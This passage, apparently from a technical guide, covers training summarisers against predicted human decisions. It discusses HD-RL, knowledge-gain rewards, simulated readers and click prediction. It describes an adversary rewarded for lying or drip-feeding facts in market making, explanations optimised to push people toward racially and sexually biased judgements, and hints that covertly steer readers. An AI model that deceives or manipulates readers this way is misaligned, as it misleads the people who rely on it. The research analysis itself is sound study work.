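A stricter control replaces the blank with another person's summary. An empty field may make a predictor less accurate if it normally receives text, and even a generic sentence about loving films might shift its predictions towards popular titles. If another person's summary works almost as well as the person's own, the policy has learned to write text that improves predictions for everyone, and the stock phrases may be the reason.

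Subtracting the blank score from the reward would change little in training, because the blank score is the same for every summary of one person and cancels when GRPO compares them. It is useful during training for choosing examples. When the predictor is right without a summary, most summaries will earn 1 and the policy will learn little. A developer can drop most of these cases, keeping some to penalise summaries that cause the predictor to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

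Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro directly on the four-option task and reached 94%, though the resulting model was useless for anything else. This ceiling suggests that the summaries miss a great deal. But the model may also have learned which titles tend to be the real ones, regardless of the person. Only running it with the person's information left blank would show how much this contributed to the 94%.

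## Rewarding a text for the decision its reader is predicted to make

People use most summaries to make decisions, and recorded choices can't show whether a summary helps them do so. In decision theory, a text is good if the people who read it choose well. To train on that standard, a developer needs to express it as a number that is available before anyone has read the text.

### From good decisions to a reward

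Shu and colleagues derive such a number in HD-RL, their method for training explanations. As before, the policy writes a text y about x, a is the reader's decision and a* is the right one. A utility function U(a, a*) gives the value of deciding a when a* is right. If P_H(a|x,y) is the share of readers who decide a after reading y, the policy should maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{a}P_H(a\mid x,y)\,U(a,a^{*})\Big]$$

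The utility function can give each kind of mistake a different weight. Suppose three quarters of the shoppers considering the leaky kettle need it for one summer and gain $10 by buying it, while the rest want it to last and lose $30. Shoppers who don't buy it gain and lose nothing. The glowing summary leads 65% of both groups to buy. The plain summary leads 50% of the one-summer shoppers to buy, and 20% of the others. Both summaries produce the right decision 57.5% of the time, but the plain one is worth $2.25 per shopper on average and the glowing one is worth nothing.

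HD-RL uses the simplest possible utility, 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, which suits its task of telling AI-written passages from human ones. All but one of the terms in the sum are then zero, and what remains is the share of readers who decide correctly. Nobody can observe that share for a text the policy has only just written, so Shu and colleagues substitute their predictor's estimate of it, q. Using q itself would give the correct-decision reward from the first section, but they chose a logarithmic version with a floor:

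$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$$

| Predicted chance of a correct decision, q | 1 + log q | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 0.002 | −5.21 | −5 |

The logarithm is steep where q is low. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12, although each change means ten more correct readers in every hundred. The floor applies when q is below about 0.0025. It prevents one extreme prediction, which may well be the predictor's mistake, from dominating an update.

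Under GRPO, the added 1 has no effect because only the relative spacing of rewards within a group matters. If three explanations of one text have q values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, using q as the reward would give them advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. With the logarithm, the advantages are about −1.4, +0.4 and +1.0. Training then encourages the explanation at 0.5, which leaves readers guessing, because its reward is far above that of the explanation that misleads them.

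The logarithm can also favour a policy that produces fewer correct decisions. A policy whose explanations always have q = 0.6 has an average log q of −0.51. One that alternates between 0.9 and 0.35 has a higher average q, 0.625, but a lower average log q, −0.58. Shu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest comparing the reward with plain q.

At high confidence, log q is safer than the log reward tested at LinkedIn. Raising the predictor's confidence from 80% to 99% increases log q by only 0.21, compared with 3.21 for the LinkedIn reward.

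### What the predictor learned from

Shu and colleagues collected Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and kept 2,260 that were between 50 and 250 words long. GPT-5.4 condensed each post to about a sentence, then used that summary to write a new post of the same length as the original. The researchers used 60% of the 4,520 texts to train the predictor, 25% to train the policy and 15% for the final trial, keeping each original in the same set as its AI counterpart.

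Each explanation is a list of two to six hints, each beginning "Look for" and naming a feature of the text, such as informal phrasing. The hints never give a verdict, because Shu and colleagues wanted readers to return to the text rather than just adopt the model's opinion. For the texts set aside for the predictor, three commercial models wrote hints, and the researchers kept the two most different sets for each text.

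Over four months, 2,452 unpaid visitors to a research website read these texts with their hints, guessed who had written them, and then learned the answer. They made 21,263 decisions, about four for each pairing of a text with a set of hints. They were right 51.3% of the time overall and 41.2% when the author was an AI.

The predictor consists of five small networks on top of a frozen open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Each network learned to convert the 5,120 numbers that represent a text and its hints in Qwen's last layer into the probability that a reader would answer "AI", and the predictor averages the five results. It is a grounded predictor, meaning that it was fitted to records of what people did rather than only prompted.

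On texts that played no part in its training, the predictor matched 71.0% of decisions. A version that received the text without the hints, much like a blank-summary baseline, matched 60.8%. The ten-point difference matters for GRPO because it compares several sets of hints for the same text. Shu and colleagues also compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, which they get by guessing the majority answer for every pairing. That ceiling is too high, because the same few answers both set the majority and test it. With four answers per pairing, the majority would match 69% of them even if every reader tossed a coin. The true limit is probably lower, which makes 71.0% a surprisingly good score.

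The policy also started as Qwen 3.6 27B. It went through its 1,130 texts three times and wrote eight sets of hints per text on each pass. That made about 27,000 sets, more than the number of human decisions used to train the predictor. Training applied a KL penalty with β = 0.04 and subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each token. An extra 100 tokens therefore had to raise log q by 0.1 to offset the token penalty, roughly a rise in q from 0.60 to 0.66. The reward depends on the right answer, but the policy isn't given that answer. It has to work out who wrote the text and then find hints that lead a person to the same conclusion.

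### The trial with 693 people

For the final trial, Shu and colleagues assigned 693 people at random to hints from one of four policies, all built on the same Qwen model:

- HD-RL, with the predictor trained on human decisions.
- The same method with a predictor trained on 21,263 synthetic decisions, which Qwen made in place of people.
- AI-preference training, in which Qwen picked the better of two sets of hints and the policy learned from its picks.
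- Verdict training, in which the policy gave its own verdict after the hints and earned 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

The participants made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. The accuracies below are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in text difficulty and participant skill.

| Training | People | Decisions | Accuracy | On human texts | On AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
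| HD-RL | 230 | 2,488 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Synthetic decisions | 136 | 1,572 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Verdict | 119 | 1,282 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| AI preference | 208 | 2,113 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for HD-RL is 60.4% to 66.8%, and its lead over each of the others is statistically significant. Most of the lead comes from AI-written texts. HD-RL's readers did 12.5 points better than the synthetic-decision group on these texts and 4.8 points better on human-written ones.

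The hints that Qwen preferred may explain the result for AI preference. Even when an AI had written the text, 83.6% of them pointed to signs of a human author, such as informality. In the earlier data, people who received hints of that kind with an AI text were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those whose hints pointed to an AI. The two kinds of hint were not randomly assigned within a text, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the texts that received each kind.

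Verdict training produced a policy that identified the author correctly in 85.7% of test cases, but its readers did so in only 54.6%, so the policy's accuracy evidently didn't make its explanations good. A reader who copied its verdicts would probably have beaten every group in the trial, including HD-RL's. Shu and colleagues left verdicts out to keep the decision with the reader. A developer who cares only about accuracy should at least test showing verdicts to readers.

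The trial had no group without hints, so it can't show whether the weaker policies helped their readers a little or harmed them. Shu and colleagues attribute the unequal group sizes to random assignment, but assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups as unequal as 230 and 119. If people were more likely to leave some groups before making a decision, the people remaining in each group might not be comparable.

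#### Why synthetic decisions made a worse reward

Shu and colleagues hypothesise that Qwen was too good at recognising AI writing to simulate a participant. It was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same texts and hints were right 51.3% of the time. A reader that already recognises AI writing doesn't depend on the hints, so its decisions give little information about which hints would help someone who needs them.

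The predictor trained on synthetic decisions had a log loss (the average of −log of the probability it gave to the actual answer) of 0.13 on new texts, compared with 0.50 for the predictor trained on human decisions. Its loss was lower because Qwen's answers were more consistent than people's. A low prediction error is therefore not a reason to choose a predictor if the decisions came from the wrong kind of reader.

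The hypothesis fits the numbers, but the trial didn't isolate it. In the prompt they print for the synthetic decisions, Shu and colleagues ask Qwen to judge whether the text is by an AI or a human, but don't ask it to answer as an ordinary reader would. A more careful simulation might have done better.

These texts are explanations rather than summaries, so HD-RL's readers had the full text and could check every hint against it. Someone who reads a summary of 200 kettle reviews usually won't look at the reviews, so an invented detail could do more damage in a summary. Applying the method to summaries would also require collecting new decisions from people who had read summaries, on questions with known right answers.

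### Rewarding what readers learn

Many summaries don't lead to a single decision with a right answer. Questions about their content do have right answers, though, and Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, use them to measure what people learn from science news. A reader answers six multiple-choice questions about a piece of research, reads an article about it, and answers the same questions again without going back to the text. The measure is the change in accuracy:

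$$\text{KGain}=\text{Acc}_{\text{post}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{pre}},\qquad g=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{post}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{pre}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{pre}}}$$

The normalised gain, g, is the gain divided by the largest gain the reader could have made. A reader who goes from 20% to 80% gains 60 of a possible 80 points, so g is 0.75. Every question includes the option "I do not know", which counts as wrong but lets the researchers distinguish ignorance from a mistaken belief.

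Soós and colleagues first tried the measure on 30 science and engineering undergraduates and 30 topics. Each student read about some topics in professional news articles, some in the original abstracts and some in posts on X. The average gains were 58.6 points for news, 54.0 for abstracts and 26.7 for posts, with no significant difference between news and abstracts. Reading times were 168, 92 and 36 seconds respectively, so students gained the most per minute from posts (about 44 points) and the least from articles (about 21). Since people read summaries to save time, a summariser trained on knowledge gain would need a length penalty, or it would drift towards article-length summaries.

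#### A reader that forgets

Real readers are too slow to score every draft, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated one by prompting GPT-4o-mini. As in Shu and colleagues' work, the model had too much knowledge, so they tried to make it behave more like a student. The simulated reader takes on one of five personas based on how the students had answered, such as a heavy abstainer or a confident guesser. After reading an article, it writes two short versions of what it might remember, and the simulation picks one. The reader then uses that memory alone to give each answer option a probability, and a random draw decides the answer.

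Soós and colleagues added these features one at a time and compared the mix of answers with that of real readers.

| Reader | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| With limited memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| With "I do not know" as well | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
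| With probabilities as well | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Telling the model to act like a student made almost no difference. Limiting its memory helped, but the biggest improvements came from letting it answer "I do not know" and sampling its answers from its stated probabilities. For the final version, the researchers tuned the settings to minimise the KL divergence between simulated and human shares of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers.

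Matching the overall mix of answers is much easier than predicting how much people will learn from a particular article. The correlation between simulated and human gains was only about 0.26 in these tests. GRPO would be a demanding use for such a simulator because it compares several articles on the same topic, and the average mix of answers doesn't show which article is best.

Soós and colleagues used the simulator more cautiously, to choose training examples. A teacher model wrote several articles for each abstract, the simulated reader scored them, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to imitate those with a positive score. On 300 new abstracts, the trained model's simulated gain was 0.168, compared with 0.149 for a version trained on unfiltered articles.

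They then used human readers to compare the trained model's articles with those of the same small model without the extra training, which drafted and revised each article. Across 20 topics, accuracy after reading was 88.1% with the trained model and 85.5% with the untrained one, and g was 0.777 compared with 0.719. Both differences were statistically significant. The raw gain was only about one point higher with the trained model, which was not significant. Readers preferred the trained model's articles in 87% of comparisons, a much larger margin than the difference in learning would suggest.

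Even the small improvement in learning may not come from the simulated reader. The trained model had learned from a teacher's articles and the model it was compared with hadn't, so imitating the teacher could explain the result. Soós and colleagues also trained a model on unfiltered articles, which would have been the right comparison, but they tested it only on simulated readers. They warn that training directly on the score could make the model fit the generated questions too closely, and might reward easily tested facts over nuance and caution.

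### Predicting where a person's judgement will settle

HD-RL needs a correct answer for each training text, and KnowledgeGain needs one for each question. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way to train without correct answers. The training target is instead what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

Two models take turns. For a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the probability p_t that the person will eventually say yes. The adversary then adds an argument, and the predictor revises its estimate to p_{t+1}. The adversary's reward is the size of the move:

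$$r_{\text{adv}}=|p_{t+1}-p_t|$$

The exchange continues until the estimate stops changing or the rounds run out. The person then reads the arguments and gives a judgement, and the predictor's loss depends on how well each of its estimates matched that judgement. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. In HD-RL, the developer discards the predictor and keeps the model that writes, because that model is the product.

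The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who can influence the event makes money by moving its probability away from the current price. A stable price therefore suggests that no available action would change the probability much. In the proposal, the event is the person's final belief, and the actions are arguments.

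Suppose the question is whether the kettle shopper should buy, and the predictor's estimate starts at 0.65. The adversary mentions the 40 leaking lids, the estimate falls to 0.20, and the adversary earns 0.45. It might then earn 0.40 by falsely claiming that the manufacturer has fixed the lid, which moves the estimate to 0.60. But exposing that lie would earn another 0.40 in the next round. Hubinger hopes the predictor learns to predict this exposure and keeps its estimate near 0.20 despite the lie, so that lying earns little or no reward. To make lies easier to expose, the adversary can question earlier copies of itself and inspect their internal workings.

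The adversary must also be myopic, optimising only its reward in the current round. Otherwise it could release facts in small pieces, or alternate good news with bad, and be rewarded for every swing. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage, because checking that a model doesn't plan beyond one step may be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

#### Objections to market making

The post concedes that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, in which case the process would settle on a falsehood. Commenters raise the more general worry that a person who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong.

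Another objection is based on comparing the proposal with debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose the person must find the sum of 1,000 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, one model can claim totals for each half of the list, and its opponent can dispute whichever half is wrong, so about ten rounds are enough to find an error. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list and would need to see about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers for smaller parts of the problem, which the person could then add up. The critic answered that such citations could be circular. The false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 could rest on the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, which could itself rest on the first claim. Circular citations are harder to rule out for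 questions that don't break down into clearly smaller ones, and most questions about summaries don't.

Training may also fail to converge. In one example from the comments, a person must estimate how many of a very large number of coins landed heads. The adversary can see all the coins, but the person can check only one at a time and assumes that half of the unchecked coins are heads. If the adversary reveals one coin per round, it moves the person's estimate by half a head each time and keeps earning rewards. If the predictor gives the true total from the start, the adversary earns nothing, so it has no incentive to help the predictor do so. Hubinger replied that an adversary isn't myopic in the required sense if it takes into account how its behaviour shapes the predictor. The critic doubted that ordinary training would produce an adversary that is myopic in that sense.

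A later paper, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), tests only part of the idea. In up to ten rounds, one model answered a question with a probability and a second copy of it argued for the largest possible change in that probability. Across five benchmark tasks, the Qwen models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 points. The GPT and Llama families mostly gained 1 to 5 points, but both lost about a point on questions about justice. Some individual models got worse on most tasks.

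Gho and colleagues didn't train the models or involve a human judge. The answering model revised its own opinion rather than predicting someone else's, so the experiment can't show whether the process would find a person's settled view. The gains are also measured against the model's first answer, so some of them may come from a chance to reconsider, which doesn't require an opponent.

### Helping and steering

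The HD-RL reward becomes a persuasion reward if its target is changed from the correct decision to one that somebody else wants. Li and Yin (2024) tested both versions on real people in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

Participants in Li and Yin's study made four kinds of judgement with advice from an AI: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation, a set of scores for how much each feature of the case had counted towards it. Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small network for each task to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. These networks were right 65% to 79% of the time.

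They then searched for scores that would produce a chosen decision. If â is the target decision and e the set of scores, the search minimises

$$-\log\hat P(a=\hat a\mid x,m,e)$$

where x is the case and m the AI's recommendation. The scores also had to add up in favour of that recommendation. This is the HD-RL reward without its floor, with the target in place of the correct answer. The search began from random numbers and didn't use the AI model that had made the recommendation, so the resulting scores were not an account of its reasoning.

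In the hostile version, the target on one task was a high income for every man and a low income for every woman. On another, it was reoffending for every black defendant and for no white defendant. New participants saw either scores manipulated towards these targets or genuine scores from standard explanation methods. The manipulated scores made decisions significantly less fair on three of the four tasks, and had a borderline effect on the toxicity task. In the benign version, the target was a best guess at the truth that combined the AI's recommendation with human judgement. Accuracy rose significantly on three tasks but not on toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

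Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the genuine ones, whether the manipulation had a hostile or benign purpose. Each participant saw only one kind, but most people who read an AI's explanation or summary also have nothing to compare it with.

In the benign result, invented reasons led people to better answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reward correct decisions. Shu and colleagues criticise Li and Yin for selecting a response without making the truth any clearer to the reader, but their own reward doesn't rule this out, because it depends on whether the predicted decision is correct and not on how the reader reaches it.

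HD-RL's hints could also work partly by steering readers towards the policy's own verdict. Shu and colleagues give the example of an AI-written post whose author is "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint can accurately describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotive language, which suggests a person. A policy that has learned which wording sways readers can therefore convey its verdict without stating it, and the reader will be wrong whenever the policy is. Comparing people with and without hints on texts that the policy misjudges would show how much this happens. If people with hints do worse, the hints are steering them. If they still catch the policy's mistakes, the hints have helped them judge for themselves.

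## Choosing the predictor and testing it before training

The best model for predicting a choice depends partly on the kind of choice. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, what they do choose. A shopper might tell a survey that she prefers the plain summary of a kettle, then buy from the page with the glowing one. A preference reward aims at stated choices. If the reward depends on purchases, clicks or decisions, the predictor has to get revealed choices right, and a language model that has learned mostly from what people write may be better at predicting stated ones.

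### Predicting real clicks on headlines

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested this on headlines. The data come from Upworthy, a viral news site that showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers between 2013 and 2015 and counted the clicks. Jung and An compared headlines that shared an article, image and opening paragraph, so only the wording differed. From each experiment they took the pair with the clearest difference in click rate. They trained on experiments before October 2014 and tested on 2,892 pairs from later ones.

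The main comparison holds the model fixed. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, first answered a prompt asking which headline it would click. Jung and An then fine-tuned the same model on click records, which makes it a grounded predictor. One version read all the headlines for a story and learned to match their shares of the clicks. In one test pair, the headlines had click rates of 1.20% and 0.27%, so the target would be 82% for the first and 18% for the second. Another version scored each headline separately and predicted its click rate as

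$$r_{ij}=\sigma\big(\alpha_i+\ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

where ℓ(h_ij) is the score of headline j for article i, and α_i is the appeal of the article itself. Without α_i, the model could learn which stories people like and credit the headlines for it. A developer who collects decisions about many products needs a similar term, or the predictor may learn which products sell and not which summaries sell them.

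| Predictor | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | 62.8% |
| Classifier using words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with answers | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on click shares | 86.5% |
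| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on click counts | 87.4% |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two 8B fine-tuning methods runs from −0.2 to 2.0 points, so the results don't establish which is better. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning is much larger. Jung and An tried to close that gap by letting Opus 5.5 reason at length and taking the majority of five votes, which reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs. A fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters still beat Opus 5.5 by 7 points on the same pairs.

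The amount of data mattered more than the size of the fine-tuned model. Performance fell by about 4 points when the model shrank from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion, and by almost 9 when the training experiments were cut to a quarter. Training took little computing, as the click-share version needed only 43 minutes on a single Apple machine.

These results need some caution. The paper is a preprint and both authors work for a company, Sigmine, so an independent replication would be valuable. The data come from one publisher and are more than ten years old, and the test leaves out the third of experiments in which no two headlines clearly differed. The fine-tuned model picked the best of all the headlines for a story, about four on average, 46% of the time, against 25% by chance. The archive is public, so a model might have memorised the winners. Jung and An checked this for Qwen3-8B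 and found that it could complete almost none of the headlines and recalled winners no more often than losers.

#### Question headlines

In the Upworthy test pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose, with a correlation of −0.174 between having a question mark and winning. The prompted Qwen3-8B tended to pick these headlines, with a correlation of +0.075. The correlation was still positive when the prompt asked which headline had the higher click rate instead of which one the model would click. For Opus 5.5's picks it was −0.072, which has the right sign but is weaker than for readers. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on click shares, the correlation for its picks was −0.176.

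A policy trained against the prompted Qwen3-8B would probably learn to write more questions and lose clicks as its reward rose. Jung and An describe the model's preference as a stated-preference cue, but they didn't survey any people. The experiment shows that prompted models' preferences differ from real clicks, but it doesn't show whether readers would also say they like question headlines.

The wording of the prompt affected accuracy. On 2,292 of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68.0% when asked which headline had the higher click rate and 65.5% when asked which it would click. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.4% and 51.1%. A developer who has to rely on prompting should therefore ask the model which option the audience chose rather than which it would choose itself.

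#### Where click records helped less

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other datasets: clicks on Microsoft's news site, viewing time on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and the ratio of likes to views for short videos. The table compares prompted Sonnet 5.5 with Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on each kind of behaviour.

| Task | Chance | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which article a reader clicked, from headlines | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
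| The same, with the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Which video a viewer watched for longer, from captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, with the viewer's past videos | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Whether a video drew many likes, from its title | 50% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| The same, with a description of four frames | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |

For news clicks, including the reader's history raised either method's score by about nine points, and fine-tuning had no reliable advantage over prompting. On 3,000 further cases, fine-tuning scored 38.1% and prompting 38.6%. For viewing time, no method that saw only captions scored far from chance, presumably because a caption gives little information about whether a video holds attention. Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting only on likes, and only when the text described what the video showed. With titles alone, its 9-point lead on 200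 new videos fell just short of significance.

Before building a predictor, it is therefore worth checking how much the text affects the choice. If most shoppers decide on price, even a perfect predictor will score two summaries of the same kettle almost equally. The source of the records also matters. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, but a shop's logs reflect what its recommendation system showed and to whom. A model fitted to such logs may learn how the recommender selects items as well as how customers choose.

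### How well prompted models simulate people

A developer without any behavioural records has to rely on prompting. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, measured how well this works across 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and risky gambles. A model reads a question and a description of the group, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The score is

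$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an equal share for every option. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people split 70–30 and the model predicts 60–40, the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, and the score is 50. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

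The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than guessing an equal share for every answer. Newer models may well do better, since scores rose steadily with size. Extra reasoning didn't help, perhaps because people often answer by rule of thumb. The models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices between actions, although many of those choices were hypothetical.

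Hu and colleagues also studied instruction tuning, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant. It improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed, but made them worse where opinion was most divided. This is a drawback for a summary predictor, because the summaries that matter most are those that readers might either choose or reject.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that the base model predicted individual responses in psychology experiments better than the assistant built from it in nearly every comparison. Their data include almost 26 million responses by 208,021 participants. The gap has grown in newer generations of Qwen models.

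The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-72B. Binz and colleagues got their best results from the base version, while on SimBench that version scored 13.3 and the instruction-tuned one 27.6. This may be partly because the studies collected predictions differently. Hu and colleagues let the tuned models state percentages in words, which suits an assistant, and read the base models' probabilities directly. Binz and colleagues read the probabilities directly from both kinds of model and gave them transcripts of whole sessions, from which a base model can pick up a participant's habits. On this evidence, a developer who can only prompt should ask a large assistant model for percentages, while one who has behavioural records should start from a base model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tunes small models on 10.7 million recorded choices and starts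 from base models for this reason, as did Jung and An.

#### Personas

A common way to make simulated readers more varied is to give each one a persona. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas at four levels of detail. The simplest contained only facts from US census data, such as age, sex, race and state. The others added increasing amounts of text written by a language model, up to free-form life stories. The more the model wrote, the further the simulated votes and opinions moved from real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, the personas with the most generated detail voted Democratic in every state. They also tended to prefer greener cars, humanities degrees and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

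Real personal details were less harmful but didn't help much either. When Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts, predictions of that person's responses hardly changed. Soós and colleagues likewise found that personas alone barely altered a simulated reader's answers. Past behaviour seems more useful than a description, judging by the nine points a reader's click history added for news.

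#### Simulated people editing summaries

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports some of the few results on summaries themselves. Participants edited AI-written summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit an audience, such as children or busy managers. Three systems produced the summaries. One ignored the edits, one used the last five edited summaries as examples, and one kept a running list of the participant's preferences. Gröner and Chiou ran the experiment first with GPT-4o as the participant and then with people.

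After one round with simulated participants, both adaptive systems beat the one that ignored edits, but they then stopped improving. Only the system that kept a list improved between the first and last rounds with people, and that result is doubtful because its users had started simply deleting sentences. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected both systems to work with people.

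The edits also differed in length, with GPT-4o's versions for children averaging 157 tokens and people's averaging 88. GPT-4o also used a less varied vocabulary and wrote text that scored as easier to read. A reward based on GPT-4o's edits would favour children's summaries nearly twice as long as the ones the participants wrote. The study is small, with 30 people left after Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 who had rushed or made no changes to the first summary. GPT-4o is also an old model.

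### Right direction, wrong size

For training, the predictor must correctly estimate how much more likely a reader is to choose well after one summary than after another. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that a model can imitate people's answers well and still get such differences wrong. It uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none, then reported their beliefs and their support for policies, and did a task that benefited the environment. Three small commercial models predicted each person's responses.

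The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale against 23 to 24. Their error on the effects of the messages was about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers, which included examples from similar people, increased the error on effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people did, that error rose from 8 points to 44.

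One cause was that the models tied actions too closely to beliefs. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning from a psychological theory. A predictor with this bias would predict that a shopper who now thinks well of the kettle will buy it.

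Li and Ji note that earlier simulations often got the direction of an effect right but exaggerated its size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses the suggestion that researchers should therefore use simulations only to rank options, but warns that such rankings are coarser than they look. If a model ranks eight summaries, the top three may actually be tied. Simulations can also underestimate effects. Jung and An cite a study by Persson and colleagues in which raw model outputs captured only 39% of the effect in the Upworthy data.

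GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so if a predictor doubles every difference, the doubling cancels out. It doesn't fully cancel when the reward includes a length penalty, because the penalty isn't doubled. Suppose an extra sentence adds 0.03 to the length penalty and raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.02. The policy should drop the sentence, but a predictor that puts the gain at 0.05 will teach it to keep the sentence. Uneven exaggeration is worse because it can also change the ranking of summaries, for example if the predictor overstates the effect of praise more than the effect of warnings.

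### When a stronger model is a worse reader

The case for a strong predictor is that guessing what people will do requires knowing a lot about them. Prompted Opus 5.5 was 18 points better than prompted Qwen3-8B on headlines, and SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning.

But a model can also have learned too much to stand in for a reader. People slow down at words they didn't expect, so a good model of a reader should give those words low probability. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews evidence from reading speed. As language models improved, their predictions at first matched reading times better, but the predictions of the most recent models match worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that the match peaked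 after about two billion tokens of training, whereas some current models were trained on 15 trillion.

Oh and Linzen give two explanations. The first is knowledge of facts. A model gives the word "Tupelo" a high probability after a phrase about where Elvis Presley was born, but many readers don't expect it. Consistent with this, Oh and Schuler (2022) found in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* that larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. The second is memory of the text. A model can use exact words from many pages back that people have forgotten.

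Both could distort a reward for summaries. Suppose a summary mentions that the kettle has the same lid as last year's model. A strong predictor may have seen complaints about that lid in its training data and predict that shoppers won't buy the kettle. Most shoppers wouldn't recognise the remark as a warning, so the policy would be rewarded for a warning that didn't reach them. In a long summary, the predictor would also give full weight to a warning in the twelfth sentence, which a real reader may have skimmed or forgotten. This is an inference, because reading times don't measure decisions, but Shu and colleagues saw something similar when their simulated reader was much better than people at spotting AI writing.

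Models may also be too rational. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma measured loss aversion, the extra weight people give to a loss over an equal gain. Four language models scored between 1.12 and 1.90, below the human benchmark of 2.25. A predictor like these might underestimate how much a one-in-five chance of a leaking lid puts people off.

A stronger model therefore helps most when prompting is the only option. With enough records of real decisions, a small fine-tuned model can do better than a strong prompted one and cost much less, because it learns from the records both what readers notice and what they miss. When records are scarce, it makes sense to start with a strong prompted model, use it to decide which texts to show people, and replace it with a fine-tuned model once their decisions have been collected.

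### Checks to run before training

All of these checks need real readers' decisions that were not used to fit the predictor. They also need several summaries of the same source, since training will compare those. A predictor that only recognises popular products can be accurate overall but useless for choosing between two summaries of the same product.

#### Accuracy against the ceiling

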